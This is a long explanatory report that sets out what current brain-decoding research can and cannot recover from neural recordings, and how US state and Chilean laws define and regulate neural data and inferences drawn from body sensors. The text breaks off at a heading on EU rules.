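The most accurate decoders use electrodes implanted in the motor areas of the brain in people who have lost the ability to speak or move. Dolan describes a 2021 study in which a man with a paralysed hand imagined writing letters by hand, and a decoder turned this into text at 90 characters a minute with 94% accuracy. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), two people typed on a virtual keyboard by attempting to move their fingers, after as few as 30 sentences of calibration.

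Meta has come closest to this without surgery. Its Brain2Qwerty system uses magnetoencephalography (MEG), in which a helmet-shaped scanner measures the tiny magnetic fields that active neurons produce. The skull barely distorts these fields, unlike the voltages that EEG measures. The scanner is a large fixed machine, not a wearable.

For the first version, 35 skilled typists in Spain read a short sentence, memorised it and typed it without seeing what they had typed. The model analysed each key press from 200 milliseconds before it to 300 milliseconds after it, and a language model corrected the output. The system got 29% of characters wrong with MEG and 65% wrong with a 64-electrode EEG cap. The EEG figure is a better guide to headbands, which also record EEG but have far fewer electrodes.

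The second version appeared in June 2026. In *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded nine people for ten hours each as they typed a total of 22,000 sentences. The system no longer needs the timing of each keypress. Its word error rate, the share of words that would need correcting, averaged 39% and was 22% for the best participant.

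Part of this accuracy comes from a language model rather than from the brain signal. According to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*, the word error rate was 55% before a fine-tuned language model turned the output into sentences. The language model writes fluently even when the signal contains little information. For one participant, the sentence "cars are not allowed on this road" was decoded as "had she not fallen down the stairs". Someone reading the transcript would have no sign that it was wrong, which would be dangerous if a court or an employer relied on it.

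The participants were healthy and actually typing, and the signal came mainly from the part of the brain that controls the fingers. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) calls the system "capable of real-time sentence decoding", but The Decoder reports that it cannot yet do this. Implants are still much more accurate, with word error rates below 2% for typing.

### Words a person only imagines

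The best evidence on inner speech comes from Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*. They studied four people with implanted electrodes, three with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) and one who had had a stroke. Imagined words produced much the same pattern of activity as words the person tried to say aloud, but weaker. Software could also decode words the participants heard or read silently. For one woman, it identified which of seven words she was hearing with 92% accuracy, compared with 14% by chance.

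Three of the four then imagined saying sentences that the researchers gave them, while a decoder turned the activity into text in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, their word error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. Two of them also tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, with error rates of 26% and 54%.

The researchers also looked for inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce. A decoder trained only on attempted speech did better than chance on imagined speech, so an implant built for speaking could pick up words its user meant to keep private. In another test, a participant memorised three arrows in order and then moved a joystick in those directions. The arrows could be decoded from a speech area while she was still waiting to move. The directions could not be decoded when she was shown a single arrow or a line drawing of the same movements, presumably because she did not need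 to repeat "up, right, up" in her head.

Two other participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the numbers the decoder produced tended to rise as they counted. But when the researchers asked people to think of something open-ended, such as a favourite film quote, the output was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. The researchers did not publish those phrases because they could not tell whether the phrases matched the person's thoughts.

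Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. In the first, they trained the decoder on examples of imagined speech labelled as silence, which stopped it from decoding inner speech without making it worse at decoding attempted speech. They have tried this only on recordings. In the second, the system decoded nothing until the user imagined a particular phrase as a password. In 98.75% of trials with one participant, it correctly detected whether the participant had imagined the phrase.

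Both safeguards limit only what one decoder outputs. The recording still contains the inner speech, so anyone with the raw data could train a different decoder without the safeguards. They therefore protect far better against an accidental leak than against a company or thief that has the data.

Other implant studies have had similar results. A Czech blog post by Pepik Hipik and Knižní kočka (2026), *„Čtení myšlenek“?*, describes an experiment with nine people who had electrodes on the surface of the brain during tumour surgery. A model identified which syllable they were imagining with a median accuracy of 80.4%, compared with 16.7% by chance. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that Neuralink's implant has voiced a patient's imagined speech in the voice they had before their illness.

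Nobody has decoded free inner speech from outside the skull. One reason, according to Jain (2026) in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, is that training a decoder requires brain recordings paired with the right words, and nobody can write down a person's spontaneous inner monologue as it happens. Jain used silent reading as a substitute. One person read about 240,000 words, flashed one at a time, over roughly 49 hours while 19 dry electrodes recorded their brain activity. The decoder identified words better than chance and kept improving with more data.

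Most other researchers use heard speech, and a finding from September 2026 casts doubt on much of that work. A leading method, from *Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2025), takes a three-second stretch of signal from the start of each word and feeds all the stretches in a sentence to a network together. Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, noticed that neighbouring stretches overlap. If the next word starts 0.2 seconds later, the same samples appear in both stretches, shifted by 0.2 seconds. The network can use this shift to infer how long each word lasted, which helps identify the word because "the" is much shorter than "tomorrow".

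In one test, researchers replaced the brain recordings with artificial signals that contained no brain activity. The network identified words from a list of 50 with 22.0% accuracy, almost the same as the 22.3% with real recordings. Accuracy was 9.5% when the network saw each stretch of the real recordings separately and so could not use the timing.

The corrected method was more useful. With a 92-word vocabulary and a language model, Jayalath and Parker Jones reached a word error rate of 65.6% from one hearing of each word and 36.6% from five hearings combined. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) had reported a best earlier rate of 88% for full sentences, on a different test. The new method still needs to know how many words there are and when each one began, and nobody has that information for private thoughts. The shortcut doesn't explain Brain2Qwerty's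 results.

### Meanings, plans and preferences

Functional MRI is too slow to follow individual words, because blood flow takes several seconds to respond and people hear two or three words a second, but it can recover some of the meaning. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin scanned three people while they listened to stories for 16 hours each. Their decoder used a language model to generate possible next words and a second model to predict how the person's brain would respond to each, then kept the words whose predicted response best matched the scan.

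The decoder produced paraphrases. When a speaker said that she didn't have her driver's licence yet, it produced a sentence about someone who had not started learning to drive. Between 92% and 94% of the words were wrong, but the gist was often right. The decoder also recovered parts of stories that people imagined telling and of silent films they watched.

The decoding method depended on willing subjects in two ways. A decoder trained on other people did barely better than chance, and people could defeat a decoder trained on themselves by counting in their heads, naming animals or telling themselves a different story. In 2025 Tang and Huth weakened the first protection by adapting a decoder to a new person with about an hour of scanning, during which the person could watch silent films. Even so, the person had to lie still and pay attention.

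Researchers have also predicted simple choices before people act on them. In 2007 John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues asked eight people to decide secretly whether to add or subtract two numbers that were about to appear. The researchers predicted the choice from brain scans with up to 71% accuracy, compared with 50% by guessing. In a 2008 study, the same group predicted, several seconds before people reported deciding, whether they would press a left or right button, but with only about 60% accuracy.

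These experiments offered two options that the researchers already knew. A real plan, such as leaving a job, isn't chosen from a known list or at a scheduled time. Preferences are just as hard to infer, because a P300 can suggest that a politician's face matters to someone but not whether they admire or hate that politician.

### Whether this amounts to mind reading

Popular accounts often claim more than the experiments show. Live Science's *New AI model converts your thought into full written speech* describes Brain2Qwerty, but the participants were moving their fingers on a keyboard. In the same article Huth, who was not part of the team, reasonably calls the work "a real step in decoding".

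Sceptics argue that many impressive results do not come from the brain. *MAD* (2024) notes criticism that EEG-to-text systems generalise poorly and have not learned a true link between brain activity and text. In 2024 Hyejeong Jo and colleagues found that several such systems performed about as well on random noise as on EEG. Jayalath and Parker Jones show that the problem also affected the better MEG studies.

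The other argument would hold even if decoders could read words perfectly. Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2024 that language is mainly a tool for communication, and that people can reason without it. If so, a speech decoder misses most thinking. Kunz and colleagues accept that their approach may be limited to counting, remembering words and similar mental habits. But private words are a large part of what people want to protect, so a decoder that reads only words could still do harm.

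Some worry that neural recordings that can't be decoded today may become readable as methods improve. Sun and colleagues describe neural data as an asset that companies can reuse for years, and warn of "inference leakage", in which a model recovers information the recording was never meant to reveal.

Better software has already improved decoding from good-quality recordings. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 contest in which every team worked on the same recordings from one implanted participant, so any gain had to come from better software. The entrants cut the word error rate from nearly 10% to under 6%. Jayalath and Parker Jones also improved their results using existing recordings. *MEG2text* (2026) found that an older model's scores for some words were informative even though those words never appeared in its final answers, and presented a method for using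 the scores.

No future model can extract more information about the words a person thought than the sensor captured. Let *W* be those words, *X* the recording and *f*(*X*) whatever a model computes from it. Information theory shows that I(*W*; *f*(*X*)) ≤ I(*W*; *X*), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. A better language model can make the guesses more plausible and more accurate, but the extra accuracy comes from patterns in how people usually talk.

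It is unknown how much a headband captures, but its four electrodes probably record very little about individual words, since a decoder using a 64-electrode cap got 65% of characters wrong even while people were typing. Decoders also need training recordings in which the words are known. A headband company might have these without planning to, if it also makes the phone app and knows what the wearer was reading or typing at each moment. The company might not need many recordings from each person. *Text Without Typing* reports that, for the median participant in Meta's second study, training on all nine people gave a word error rate of 47.8%, compared with 66.5% for training on that person alone.

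The warning is therefore strongest for implant recordings, which already contain decodable inner speech. It is also plausible for long MEG recordings made while people listened or typed. Future models applied to years of headband data from sleep or meditation are more likely to detect signs of illness, age or identity than to decode sentences.

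## What the law counts as neural data

A sleep headband and a watch can both estimate when their wearer was in REM sleep. In Connecticut, the headband's estimate is neural data because it comes from measuring the brain, but the watch's estimate almost certainly isn't, because it comes from the pulse and arm movement. Most US laws on neural data similarly protect information based on its source, regardless of what it reveals.

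Legislators had already treated genetic data this way. Since 1998, for example, Illinois has had a law on how employers and insurers use genetic information. A rule based on source is fairly easy to apply, because a company knows whether its product contains an EEG sensor and nobody has to judge how sensitive each recording is. But the rule doesn't cover someone who learns the same fact about a person from another source.

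### From Chile to six US states

In October 2021 Chile became the first country to protect brain data in its constitution. The amendment extended the right to physical and psychological integrity by requiring legislators to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. It doesn't define brain activity and leaves the detailed rules to later legislation.

The amendment still had an effect, because Chileans can ask a court directly to protect certain constitutional rights. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, bought an EEG headset from Emotiv and objected to the company keeping his recordings. Emotiv argued, among other things, that it had anonymised the data. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his recordings.

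The US laws are state laws and are more specific. The Neurorights Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by Rafael Yuste, did much of the campaigning for them. Yuste is a neuroscientist who had also worked with Chilean senators on the amendment. According to the foundation's *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*, four states adopted protections, mostly with very little opposition. The votes were 38–0 and 76–0 in California's two houses, and 61–1 and 34–0 in Colorado's.

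| State | Signed | In force | Nervous system covered | Excludes non-neural information | Limited to identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | April 2024 | August 2024 | Central and peripheral | No | Probably |
| California | September 2024 | January 2025 | Central and peripheral | Yes | No |
| Montana | May 2025 | October 2025 | Central and peripheral | Yes | No |
| Connecticut | June 2025 | July 2026 | Central only | No | No |
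| Vermont | June 2026 | January 2028 | Central only | No | No |

In September 2026, Delaware became the sixth state with a law covering neural data, and that law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*. The federal MIND Act is only a bill and would mainly order a study.

Except in Montana, these laws add neural data to the list of "sensitive" data in a general consumer privacy law. Businesses that handle sensitive data have stricter duties, which usually include getting consent. In California, the extra protection applies only when a business uses the data to infer something about a person.

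### How the definitions differ

The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord. The peripheral nervous system is the nerves that connect them to the rest of the body. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) covers measurements of either system if a device can process the information or help process it. California's definition also covers both systems.

Connecticut and Vermont cover only information "generated by measuring the activity of an individual's central nervous system". Connecticut's legislators had a wider version available in another bill, LegiPlex's *Substitute Bill No. 1356*, which used the words "central or peripheral". Victory (2025), in *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, doubts that anyone can fully separate data from the two systems, because they work together. That may be true of the nerves, but most consumer devices are easy enough to sort,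 such as an EEG headband that measures the brain or a wristband that senses muscle activity.

A definition of neural data that includes the peripheral nervous system could cover almost anything a person does, because nerves control every voluntary movement and influence the heart, the pupils and breathing. California's legislators dealt with this by excluding information "inferred from nonneural information". The statute doesn't explain that phrase, but a committee analysis of the bill treats pupil dilation, motor activity and breathing rate as non-neural. The analysis, quoted in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, Mahoney's (2024) memo for California's privacy regulator, justifies the exclusion on the ground that "all human behavior is ultimately the result of nervous system activity".

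Montana Code Annotated's *30-23-102. Definitions* (2025) defines "neurotechnology data" to include information captured by neurotechnology, information from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system, and data associated with the activity of neurons or of glial cells, which support them. It excludes "the downstream physical effects of neural activity", and the text of the law includes the same three examples of these effects.

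Connecticut and Vermont have no such exclusion, so a customer there could argue that a watch that estimates sleep stages is measuring the brain indirectly. A court would probably reject this argument because the watch measures blood flow and movement, but in California the exclusion would settle the question.

Colorado's law treats "biological data" as sensitive and includes neural data in that category. But it defines biological data as body measurements "used or intended to be used" for identification. Victory reads this limit as applying to neural data too, and concludes that the law may cover few consumer products, since companies don't currently use neural data to identify people.

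On that reading, the limit leaves out the uses that should most worry a headband owner. If the maker used the recordings to estimate who was depressed, the neural-data category would not cover them, though Colorado's separate category for data that reveal a health condition might.

The identification limit probably applies to neural data, because the section that changes the law adds only biological data to the sensitive category, and courts usually give such a section more weight than a statement of purpose. But a court could reasonably decide otherwise, because in the findings at the start of the act, the legislature lists biological data and neural data as separate additions and attaches the limit only to the first.

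### Five hard cases

As of December 2026, no regulator or court appears to have publicly applied any of these definitions to a company. The answers below therefore come from the wording of the laws, and some are open to dispute.

| Signal | Colorado | California | Montana | Connecticut and Vermont |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG from a headband | Neural | Neural | Neural | Neural |
| Muscle voltage from a wristband | Probably neural | Unclear | Probably not | Not neural |
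| Heart rate from a watch | Probably not | Not neural | Not neural | Not neural |
| Movement from a phone's accelerometer | Probably not | Not neural | Not neural | Not neural |
| Gait detected through Wi-Fi | Probably not | Not neural | Not neural | Not neural |

Only the EEG headband is an easy case, and even it can produce both protected and unprotected data. The Muse S Athena's heart-rate and movement readings are not neural data in most of these states. Its blood-oxygen reading, however, depends on how active neurons are. The California committee counted the "metabolic processing" of neurons as neural information, so the reading would probably qualify there. In Montana, a company might argue that blood oxygen is a downstream physical effect and therefore not neural data.

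The wristband is the hardest to classify. When a nerve cell that controls a muscle fires, its group of muscle fibres almost always fires too, so the voltage on the skin closely follows the output of the nerves. It is therefore reasonable to describe the band as measuring the peripheral nervous system, but a manufacturer could answer that the electrodes measure muscle, which isn't part of the nervous system.

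California's committee and Montana's statute both treat "motor activity" as non-neural, which helps the manufacturer. But the phrase could mean the movement itself, and the band can pick up a muscle signal without any visible movement, so neither exclusion clearly settles whether the band's data is neural. That question doesn't arise in Connecticut and Vermont, because the band doesn't measure the brain or spinal cord.

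Heart rate, phone movement and gait all depend on nerves, but the sensors measure blood, acceleration and reflected radio waves. Colorado's law does not exclude non-neural information, so someone could argue that heart rate is neural data because it reflects the activity of the nerves that regulate it. The argument is weak because the heart generates its own beat and nerves only speed it up or slow it down.

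Some of these signals are protected under other legal categories. Colorado's biological data include measurements of "an individual's body or bodily functions", so heartbeat or gait measurements would qualify if a company used them to identify someone. The Vermont General Assembly's *S.71* (2025), which the governor signed on 16 June 2026, lists gait as an example of biometric data when a company uses it to identify a specific consumer. Vermont treats biometric data, and information derived from them, as sensitive.

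This can produce odd results. A company in Colorado that used Wi-Fi signals to recognise visitors by their walk would be handling sensitive data, but a headband company that estimated its customers' moods from EEG might not be, if the identification limit applies.

### Who has to comply

Each statute applies only to certain organisations, so a company can hold neural data without being covered. The conditions for Colorado, California and Connecticut come from Spivack and Victory (2025), in *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025*, and Vermont's come from S.71.

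| State | An organisation has to comply if it |
|---|---|
| Colorado | handles the personal data of about 100,000 residents a year, or of 25,000 if it also profits from selling such data |
| California | has annual revenue above about $25 million, or trades in the data of 100,000 residents or households, or earns half its revenue from selling data |
| Montana | sells genetic tests to consumers, or handles genetic data |
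| Connecticut | handles the personal data of 35,000 consumers, or any sensitive data, or offers personal data for sale |
| Vermont | handles the personal data of 35,000 consumers, or the sensitive data of 3,000, or offers the data of 3,000 for sale |

Only Vermont residents count towards the state's threshold of 3,000 consumers, and Vermont has about 650,000 people. A company whose customers were spread evenly across the country would need about 1.6 million of them to reach it. Visitors to its website may count towards the general threshold of 35,000, but a small headband maker could easily stay below both, whereas in Connecticut one customer's EEG is enough for the law to apply. *From Maple to Mind Taps*, by Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, nonetheless calls Vermont's threshold a low bar that will catch start-ups.

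Employees are a larger omission. S.71 doesn't count people as consumers when they act as employees, and the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 25-113* (2025) exempts data that an employer collects and uses in the course of someone's job. A haulage firm that had its drivers wear EEG caps to detect drowsiness would therefore probably not need their consent under either law. California's privacy law does cover employees, and a California bill from early 2026, AB 1883, proposed to ban employers from using surveillance tools that collect neural data.

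Montana has the biggest gap. Its legislators added neurotechnology data to the state's Genetic Information Privacy Act, which regulates an "entity", defined as an organisation that offers genetic tests to consumers or that "collects, uses, or analyzes genetic data". The Montana Legislature's *An Act Revising the Genetic Information Privacy Act* (2025) changed many parts of the older law but not this definition. A company that sells EEG headbands and handles no genetic data is therefore not an entity, so it has no duty under the act to get consent, secure the data or delete them on request.

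The legislature probably didn't intend this. In its findings, it complained that wearable neurotechnology outside medicine operates "without regulation or data protection standards", which describes the companies that the definition omits. Other parts of the act also look hastily edited. For example, an entity has to explain how it will use neurotechnology data collected through its "genetic testing product or service", but few genetic testing products collect neurotechnology data.

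A court might stretch the definition because the amendment would otherwise achieve almost nothing. But the wording is clear, and judges are often unwilling to rewrite a definition just because the result seems unwise. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) also concluded that the amendment does not widen the range of regulated companies. Illinois legislators avoided the problem in a 2026 bill, SB 2994, which extends a similar genetic privacy law. The bill's definition of a covered entity includes any organisation that sells neurotechnology to consumers or that collects, uses or analyses neurotechnology data (Cooley, 2026).

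Montana's act allows state agencies to collect, store, use or share neurotechnology data only under a specific state law, a search warrant or an investigative subpoena. This rule applies regardless of how the act defines an entity, so the act may protect people in Montana better from the police than from the company that made their headband.

### Vermont's rights without duties

A month before signing S.71, Vermont's governor signed a different law about the brain, H.814. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) took effect on 18 May 2026. It recognises six rights:

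- privacy of mental and neural data
- freedom of thought
- freedom from discrimination in neurotechnology
- the right to change one's mind about using neurotechnology
- protection from unauthorised access to brain activity or manipulation of it
- protection from unauthorised changes to mental functions that are critical to personality

The list is broader than anything in the other state laws, but the act doesn't define neurotechnology or neural data, places no duty on anyone and sets no penalty. So if a headband company sold a customer's EEG, the customer would have no procedure for enforcing these rights against it.

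According to Cooley, the original bill would have required companies to get consent before processing neural data and to delete the data within a set time if a person withdrew consent. It would also have allowed individuals to sue and banned devices from bypassing a person's conscious decisions without consent. Legislators removed all of these provisions before the bill passed.

They left the details to the state's Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council, which must recommend protections and propose definitions by 15 January 2027. Chile's amendment is just as general, but Girardi could rely on it because Chile already let individuals enforce constitutional rights. S.71 will give Vermonters enforceable protection in 2028, but only the attorney general will be able to bring cases.

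Other states are still deciding how to regulate neural data. Cooley counted nine bills in six states in the first six weeks of 2026. Virginia's bill would class neural data as biometric data, while New York's would regulate the data brokers who trade in them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* (2026). Some bills have failed, including California's SB 44 on brain-computer interfaces, which died in February 2026.

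### Whether brain data are special

The Neurorights Foundation recommends that new laws protect only neural data and exclude information inferred from other body sensors. The foundation uses a definition of neural data that the American Medical Association adopted in June 2025. The association considers neural data extremely sensitive because they can reveal a person's health, emotions, mental states and cognitive functioning.

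Colorado's legislature gave the further reason that people can't choose which neural information to disclose and probably won't understand how much of it others can decode, now or in the future. Someone wearing a headband can't withhold part of the signal the way they could skip a question on a health questionnaire. The legislature also found that neural data always contain information that may link them to a person, because every brain is unique. That finding is too strong, since recognizing people from EEG often fails after a long gap or a change of headset.

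The foundation also argues that a narrow bill can pass almost unanimously, while a broad one may fail and protect nobody. It reports that legislators considered and rejected wider protection in all four states that had passed laws by mid-2025. It calls data from other body sensors "much less sensitive" and adds that each kind has its own industry lobbying against regulation. The medical association also opposes a wider definition, arguing that data from other sensors are a distinct category that needs its own rules.

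Critics call this approach neuroessentialism, the belief that the nervous system and its data are fundamentally different from other sensitive information. Victory argues that it also encourages "neurohype", exaggerated claims about what neurotechnology can do. Heart rate, breathing, sweat and speech may reveal as much about a person's emotions as EEG does, or more. If the law is meant to protect feelings and thoughts, Victory argues, it makes little sense to exempt a company because it used a different sensor.

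For consumer devices, the experiments mostly support the critics. Pulse and movement recordings have revealed people's sex, identity and early signs of Parkinson's disease, in some cases more accurately than EEG has. People can't easily withhold these signals either. The foundation's claim that non-neural data are much less sensitive is therefore hard to defend as a general rule.

Supporters of the narrow approach can reply that a law has to limit what it covers. Typing involves the nervous system, and Victory accepts that treating all typing data as sensitive could be unworkable. But legislators could also avoid this problem by regulating what companies do with data, and Victory recommends that they decide which uses or outcomes concern them.

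One reason for the law to single out brain recordings is that some information has come only from them. Researchers have decoded words that people just imagined, and no one has done anything similar with data from a watch. Old recordings may also reveal more as decoders improve, so it makes sense to protect them now.

This reply is strongest for implants, because the evidence on imagined words comes from them. But Colorado's legislature found that medical rules typically cover implants already, and it passed its law mainly because those rules didn't cover consumer headbands. Headband recordings are more likely to reveal sleep patterns or illness than words. That is a good reason to treat them as sensitive, but on present evidence it is an equally good reason to protect watch recordings.

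## Laws that regulate the inference and not the sensor

Many lawyers and ethicists share Victory's doubts about rules based on the sensor. They want the law to protect what a company learns about a person, whatever signal it used. The World Economic Forum (2025) calls this regulators' "ultimate task". A few laws already do this for some kinds of information.

### The argument for regulating inferences

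Magee, Ienca and Farahany (2024), in *Beyond neural data*, give the most detailed version of the argument. It has four steps:

1. Watches, headsets and headbands record many signals besides EEG, and software can use several of them to estimate a person's mental state.
2. Neural data deserve protection because of what they reveal. Colorado's legislature gave this reason itself, citing health, emotions and mental states, and the reason applies equally to eye tracking.
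3. A raw recording means nothing until somebody processes it. Magee and colleagues compare it to ink, which has meaning only when someone arranges it into words.
4. A law that protects EEG but not eye tracking therefore treats equally risky data differently. Magee and colleagues think this happened because legislators borrowed definitions from medicine and science, which serve diagnosis and research, not the protection of rights.

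They conclude that the law should protect "cognitive biometric data", meaning neural data plus data from other body sensors that could "be processed and used to infer mental states", such as thoughts, feelings, desires and intentions.

The first step is weaker than they suggest. They write that researchers have predicted traits such as sexual orientation and mental illness with "remarkable accuracy", but many such predictions are less accurate on new people. Their definition doesn't depend on accuracy, though, and wrong guesses can also harm people. A bigger limitation is that the definition covers only mental states, while the strongest results from watches concern identity, sex and Parkinson's disease. Pulse data would be covered because they could reveal stress, but it is less clear that wrist movement data would be.

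Magee and colleagues want this data to have four protections that most privacy laws already give sensitive data: informed consent, limits on collection and purpose, rights to see and correct data, and security. They think the right to correct data matters more for inferences than for raw signals, because a person can dispute a label such as "anxious" but not a voltage reading. They also want devices to process raw data locally or encrypt it end to end by default.

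In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026), Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, accepts that laws on neural data are necessary but calls them "far from sufficient", because other data can reveal so much about the mind. Solove's *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (2026) explains why widening the category of protected data doesn't solve this. Ordinary data can reveal sensitive facts when a company combines them. In 2012 the New York Times described how the retailer Target had used purchases such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins to predict which customers were pregnant. AI also finds unexpected connections, so nobody can list in advance which data are sensitive. A law that ignores inferences is therefore easy to get around, but counting them may make nearly all personal data sensitive.

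Solove's earlier article, *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), proposes that protection should depend on the harm and risk of collecting, using and sharing data, not on the type of data.

Some of Solove's examples make inference look more reliable than it is. Solove cites accuracies of 65% for drug use, 85% for political party and 95% for race from Facebook likes. These figures match those in a 2013 study by Michal Kosinski and colleagues, who reported them as AUCs. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, so the result for drug use is only modestly better than guessing. But Solove's argument requires only that some inferences work well, and some clearly do.

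In *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (The Transmitter, 2026), José Muñoz of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that regulating how neural data is used would protect people without obstructing basic neuroscience. States define neural data differently, which makes it harder for universities to collect and share recordings. A rule based on the data's source also treats a recording the same way whether a laboratory uses it to study sleep or a company uses it to build customer profiles. The burden on universities may be smaller than this suggests, because many state privacy laws exempt research that follows the usual ethics rules.

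Muñoz's main example is the Chilean case against Emotiv, in which Muñoz contributed to a brief supporting Guido Girardi. Girardi's complaints were all about what the company did with the data. He could get his own recordings only by buying a "Pro" licence. Otherwise they stayed in the company's cloud, even after a customer deleted the account, and the privacy policy let Emotiv share them for purposes he had never specifically approved.

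The case only partly supports a rule based on use, because Girardi could rely on a constitutional amendment that names brain activity. A customer with the same complaint about a watch could not rely on those words. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* points out that Chilean law still doesn't settle how to treat information inferred from neural activity outside medicine.

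The three proposals would create duties at different moments. Magee and colleagues' would impose them when a sensor records data that could reveal a mental state. Muñoz's would base them on how the recording is used. Solove's would regulate a crude guess that an insurer uses to refuse cover more strictly than an accurate guess that harms nobody.

### Objections

The obvious objection to these laws is that they are vague, since almost any behaviour could reveal something about the mind and a company might not know whether the law applies to it. Magee and colleagues reply that laws on biometric identification have the same difficulty and that regulators can issue guidance. Limiting the definition to body sensors also helps, because it excludes shopping lists and social media posts. But the comparison with identification understates the difficulty, because a regulator can test whether a system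 picks out the right person but often has no way to check whether it has correctly inferred a feeling.

It is also unclear how accurate an inference must be before the law applies to it. If a detector is right about anger 57% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time, a company could argue that the detector reveals nothing. If the law accepted that argument, companies would have an incentive to understate their models' accuracy, and people harmed by wrong labels would have no protection.

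A law would also be too broad if it treated data as sensitive whenever someone could use them to infer an illness, because a supermarket would then need special permission to keep its receipts. The usual solution is to apply the strict rule only when a company actually draws the inference. This exempts ordinary receipts, but it also lets a company stockpile recordings and perhaps sell them to a buyer who will draw the inference later.

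The hardest objection to answer is that a regulator can buy a headband and look for electrodes, but has no similar way to find out what inferences a company runs on its servers. The company may also never record the sensitive trait. Suppose a watch maker's model sorts customers into 50 unnamed groups, and customers in group 17 respond well to advertisements for sleeping pills. Many of them may be depressed, but the company's files never mention depression, and its staff may not know what the group has in common.

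An investigator could still compare the group with known diagnoses, or send the system test recordings and see how the output changes. Former employees and internal documents also help. This takes much more work than checking for a sensor, so a small regulator enforcing an inference rule may catch only companies that label their customers openly.

Laws that regulate inference also face a constitutional objection in the United States. Yaeger's (2026) article on a proposed neural privacy law in Minnesota lists constitutional barriers among the fundamental challenges. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of doctors' prescribing records for marketing, and it treated creating and sharing information as speech. A company might argue that its estimate of a customer's health is its own opinion. Requiring consent is probably safer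 than forbidding certain conclusions outright, but this is untested for neural or wearable data.

Companies may favor rules based on use because such rules can be weaker, letting them collect data first. *When Thought Becomes Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that firms such as Meta and Neuralink will prefer regulation based on risk to strict limits on types of data. A state can use both approaches, restricting companies' collection of EEG as well as health inferences from any source.

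### Inference rules in US states

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, goes furthest in regulating health inferences. It protects information that identifies a person's past, present or future physical or mental health. This includes information a company derives from non-health data "by any means, including algorithms or machine learning", so a depression estimate based on movement would count. The act also lists vital signs and bodily functions, so a watch's heart-rate readings may qualify before anyone analyses them. A company must get consent to collect more than the product a person asked for requires, and a signed authorisation to sell any of this information.

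The act already applies to companies of any size. People can sue under the state's consumer protection law, which partly addresses the concern about weak regulators. The act doesn't protect people acting as employees.

California gives neural data special protection only if a business collects or processes them to infer characteristics about the person. The protection therefore covers a company that uses EEG to estimate personality, but not one that uses the same signal only to let someone steer a game. Even when this protection applies, California doesn't generally require consent from adults. Customers have a right to tell the business to limit its use of the data, but the business may still do whatever an average customer would expect of the product. Someone who buys a headband for its "brain age" feature probably couldn't use this right to stop the estimate while keeping the feature.

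Other parts of California law apply regardless of which sensor is used. The state's legal definition of personal information includes inferences a business draws to build a profile of someone. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that a business must disclose such inferences to the person they describe, if that person asks, even if it generated them internally. Under regulations in force since January 2026, a business must also assess the risks before it uses systematic observation to infer things such as the health or performance of its workers and students.

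Delaware's HB 380, which takes effect in January 2027, is the newest of these laws. According to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026), it treats inferences as sensitive when a company uses them "to reveal or identify" a sensitive category, such as a health condition. A watch maker could record pulse to count calories without handling sensitive data, but if it used the recordings to find customers with depression, those inferences would be sensitive. It would then need consent, and the processing would have to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to a disclosed purpose.

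According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the law lets people ask a company for the inferences it has made about them and for a list of the third parties that received their data, which makes hidden inferences easier to find. A company can sell sensitive data only if the customer consents and the sale is strictly necessary for something the customer requested, and it must keep the record of consent for five years. The law also applies to third parties that acquire the data, which reduces the risk that a company will sell recordings to someone else who then draws the inference.

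Delaware also regulates decisions based on these inferences. If an insurer refuses someone cover because of a stress score from a wellness company, the insurer must tell the person, describe the data it relied on and, where technically feasible, offer a human review unless delay would harm the person. These duties cover any resident, including job applicants and employees, whom the rest of the law mostly leaves out. For people at risk from a bad detector, these duties may help more than the definition of sensitive data, because they give people a chance to learn that a score exists.

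A small company could easily stay below the threshold of 10,000 consumers in Delaware's law, as it could in Vermont. Connecticut's law applies to a company that handles any sensitive data, and Washington's has no threshold, although Delaware News calls Delaware's threshold the lowest in the nation.

### EU rules on indirect evidence and on emotions

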